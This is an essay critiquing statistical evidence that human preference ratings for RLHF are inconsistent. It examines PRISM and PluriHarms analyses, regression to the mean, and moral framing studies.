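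Suppose 700 of 1,000 people truly approve, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The first time they are asked, 340 people say they disapprove: 270 who truly disapprove and 70 who approve but answered wrongly. When the company asks these 340 again, 63 of the 70 give their true answer and 27 of the 270 answer wrongly, so 90 of them, or 26%, now say they approve.

Asking the other 660 people, who first approved, again would reveal the problem. Ninety of them would switch to disapproval, matching the 90 who switched to approval, so overall approval would stay at 66%. But 90 people are 26% of the disapprovers and only 14% of the approvers, so someone who compared the percentages could mistake this for persuasion even with data on everyone.

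This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. For graded ratings, the expected second rating is

average + r × (first rating − average)

where r is the test-retest correlation and the average and spread stay the same. With an average of 60 and a correlation of 0.84, people who first gave a rating of 20 will give about 26 the next time. A researcher who rewords an item only for its harshest critics will see this 6-point rise even if the new wording has no effect.

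The remedy is to split the disapprovers at random, showing half the new wording and half the original again. If 40% approve after reading the new wording and 26% after rereading the original, the 14-point difference is evidence that the change in wording had an effect.

### The PRISM analysis

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable opinions in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

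The 15-point threshold was chosen because it was about one standard deviation of the gaps, and a gap that large is described as more than ordinary noise. But if gaps follow a bell curve around zero, 32% of them will be larger than one standard deviation in either direction, whatever their cause.

PRISM does contain some repeated content. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had identical prompts and answers, and in 44 of these the answers also came from the same model. The gaps in the 44 cases ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their likely cause:

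| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misused the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
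| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases show that some people give the same exchange very different ratings when they rate it twice, but not how often this happens. They include only repeats with gaps of at least 15 points, and the analysis doesn't report how many identical repeats had smaller gaps. This selection also inflates the average gap. If each rating had a noise SD of 22 points, repeats would differ by about 25 points on average, but the repeats that differed by at least 15 points would differ by 35 on average.

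Some of the 44 cases may also not be exact repeats. One person rated the same polite reply to a thank-you message 100 and then 50. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM ratings as judgments of whole conversations, so the rater may have been reacting to better or worse advice earlier in the chat.

The sorting is weak evidence about causes. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But they had already treated generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so the match partly follows from how they sorted the cases. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that different causes can produce the same ratings.

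Another problem appears in a robustness check on a wider pool of PRISM pairs, where 54% of pairs were inconsistent when the prompts were only loosely similar and 55% when they were identical. If the measure captured inconsistency about the same content, the share of inconsistent pairs should have fallen as the content became more alike. PRISM participants often rated several models' answers to one prompt, so many of these pairs probably compare a better answer with a worse one.

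### The PluriHarms analysis

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. Everyone rated all the prompts in a random order, which took a median of 65 minutes. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the study can't be used to answer the first of the five questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this dataset and judged the prompts in three of the pairs to be equivalent. Across those three pairs, 16.7% of the 281 comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points.

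| Topic of the pair | Average ratings | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Noise alone could produce the 16.7%. If the gaps follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, 16.7% of them will be larger than 30 points. That standard deviation corresponds to noise of about 15 points (21.7 / √2) in each rating.

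A rough check against the other four pairs suggests that noise of about 15 points is plausible, though at the higher end. In each pair, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but between 3% and 11% of raters put the other one ahead by more than 15 points. If everyone's true ratings differed by the average amount, noise of 8 to 18 points would explain these reversals.

However, a single bell curve doesn't fit the rest of the data. With 15 points of noise, only about half of the gaps would be 15 points or less, but 71% were. The ratings contain many small gaps and a few very large ones. Occasional slips could cause that pattern, and so could a minority of raters who react strongly to wording. Repeating items word for word would distinguish these explanations, because slips would still occur.

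Noise can't easily explain the reactor pair's average shift of 14.9 points. Even if the gaps had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error with 91 raters would be about 3 points. People did rate the two prompts differently, but the prompts may describe different dangers, so the difference could be a reasonable response to their content.

The other two pairs aren't clearly equivalent either. One of the app prompts asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other leaves out that condition and asks for detailed steps. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks about executives in general and the other about the current CEO. A single researcher judged whether the pairs were equivalent, which Ghafouri and colleagues list as a limitation.

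The way Li and colleagues wrote the prompts adds to the doubt. They had an AI model turn each of 5,692 starting prompts into 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two very similar prompts in the final set may therefore be versions the model wrote to differ in harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart to prompts that differed only in wording. The survey did not repeat any prompt exactly. Their evidence does not establish whether individual participants' ratings depend on framing, either in PluriHarms or in the survey.

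### The harm labels that flipped

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues used three AI models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's ratings within a theme / variance expected for random prompts

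A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The ratio doesn't measure self-disagreement, because every prompt in a theme is different. A rater who gives all privacy prompts the same score gets a ratio of zero, while one who separates mild privacy risks from serious ones gets a higher ratio. Careful raters may therefore score worse on this ratio in a dataset designed to cover every level of harm.

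Raters with below-median ratios rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but removing half of the raters would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure also seems too high. To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent ones changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine the results of two opposite filters. If so, removing the less consistent raters alone flipped about 11% of the labels.

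Some labels would also flip if the researchers removed raters at random. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, so the analysis needs a comparison with random removal. A flipped label also doesn't show which majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

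### Replies to the noise and inattention objections

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that better statistical models of noise could handle these inconsistencies. They argue that the causes need different remedies, since a developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion but rewrite a question that people misread. They add that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so the inconsistency isn't symmetric.

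The first argument is sound. You can't tell from a rater's large estimated error rate whether to replace the rater or the question. The second is much weaker, because the limits of the scale could create the same pattern. A strict rater whose scores for dangerous prompts cluster near 100 has little room to vary within a dangerous theme, which lowers the inconsistency ratio. Strict raters could then look more consistent than permissive ones even if both were equally noisy.

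One reply to the objection that raters were not paying attention is that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and answered consistently on clear cases. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 raters for failing any of three checks. The remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

This is a good reply to the claim that carelessness explains everything, but attentive people's ratings are also noisy on close calls. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept only participants who passed an attention check in both rounds of their moral dilemma retest, and 14% of the ratings still crossed the midpoint. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that inconsistency varied with framing and content, but without exact repeats, the variation with framing is still in dispute.

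Their practical advice would fix the main problem. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and adding reworded versions of items for important datasets. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings. The cheaper version of their rewording test has the usual limits of a one-frame design.

### Moral framing in the same people

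Philosophers have used framing effects to argue that moral intuitions are unreliable, so it matters how many people these effects influence. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) tried to estimate this from experiments that showed each person one frame. In one experiment, participants judged whether it was worse for a man selling his car to lie about a defect to a friend than to a stranger. When the stranger version came first, 88% said lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that a randomly chosen person had a 22% chance of giving a different answer if the order changed.

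That figure is a minimum, because it is exact only if nobody's answer shifted in the opposite direction. With approval-style totals of 88% and 66%, between 22% and 46% of people could give different answers under the two orders, and some of those differences would be noise.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people under both frames for four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

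The study probably had no same-frame repeats, because when the two researchers published their retest of moral dilemmas a year later, they knew of only one earlier direct test of how stable such judgments are, and it was by another team. Without such repeats, the rate of switching between frames includes an unknown amount of ordinary inconsistency.

The later retest gives a rough idea of how much. Its 14% rate includes only ratings that crossed the midpoint of the scale. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, so a study that counts every change among "should", "neither" and "should not" needs a baseline of about 25%. The rate also varied by dilemma, with 8% of ratings crossing the midpoint in the surgeon case and 20% in another.

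Counting people instead of answers raises the baseline further. In the retest by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 54% of participants crossed the midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas. A framing study that counted people who switched at least once could therefore find that most did, even if the frames had no effect.

If 25% of answers crossed the midpoint between two frames, and the 14% baseline applied, the formula would put the share of frame-dependent raters at 0.11 / 0.72, or about 15%. That baseline would be appropriate only for similar dilemmas, with about a week between the two answers. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make participants less likely to remember the dilemmas, so the retest is strictly a placebo rewording, not an exact repeat.

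Separating framing from noise matters more for explaining a shift than for the philosophical conclusion. Someone who condemns an act on Monday and approves of it on Friday was wrong at least once, whether or not the wording changed. But if the switching is mostly noise, neutral wording won't make the judgments much more reliable.

### If approval is constructed on each occasion

Every method that estimates an error rate assumes that a rater has a settled opinion and may misreport it. Many psychologists instead think that people often construct an opinion when asked for it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one version of this view, in which a person holds many considerations about an issue and draws on whichever come to mind.

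Suppose a rater has three reasons to approve of an item and two to reject it, and answers according to whichever one comes to mind. This rater approves 60% of the time and gives different answers on 48% of exact repeats. A true-and-error analysis would give an error rate of 40%, although the rater never made a mistake. If frame B brings one of the objections to mind twice as often, approval falls to 50%, which is a real framing effect even though the rater has no true opinion for the frame to change.

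The six experiments in *Moral preference reversals*, with 719 participants in total, show that a moral judgment can depend on how researchers ask for it. Participants rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they judged the actions separately, but the order reversed when they judged them side by side. This fits the idea that people construct their judgments, but it isn't a pure framing effect. Seeing both actions together makes the number of lives saved easier to compare, and a person with stable values might reasonably give that number more weight.

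The strongest form of the constructed view, in which people bring nothing stable to the question, is hard to reconcile with the retest data. The correlation between rounds in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study would have been about zero if each person had started from scratch, but it was 0.66. A weaker form, in which each person has a stable tendency to approve but no fixed answer, fits the data well. Under that form, many of the statistics keep their meaning:

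| Statistic | Meaning if approval is constructed each time |
|---|---|
| Net shift | The change in the average chance of approval |
| Self-disagreement rate | The chance that two answers to the same wording differ |
| Excess switching | The average squared change in raters' chances of approving |
| Variance components of graded ratings | How raters' long-run averages differ across items and frames |
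| Standard error of measurement | How far ratings typically fall from a rater's own average |
| Error rate, true approval and q | None, because they require a settled opinion |

The decision procedure still works because none of its questions depends on people having a true opinion. A study can show that a frame changes how often people approve without assuming that either frame elicits a true opinion.

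Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible, but they want to distinguish such people from those with no preference at all. Collecting repeated answers to several items can help. A rater with weak preferences might approve of some items 75% of the time and others 25% of the time, while a rater with no preferences would approve of them all equally often. With only two answers per item, it would be hard to tell which kind an individual rater is, because someone with those weak preferences would contradict themselves on 37.5% of repeats and someone answering by coin flip on 50%.
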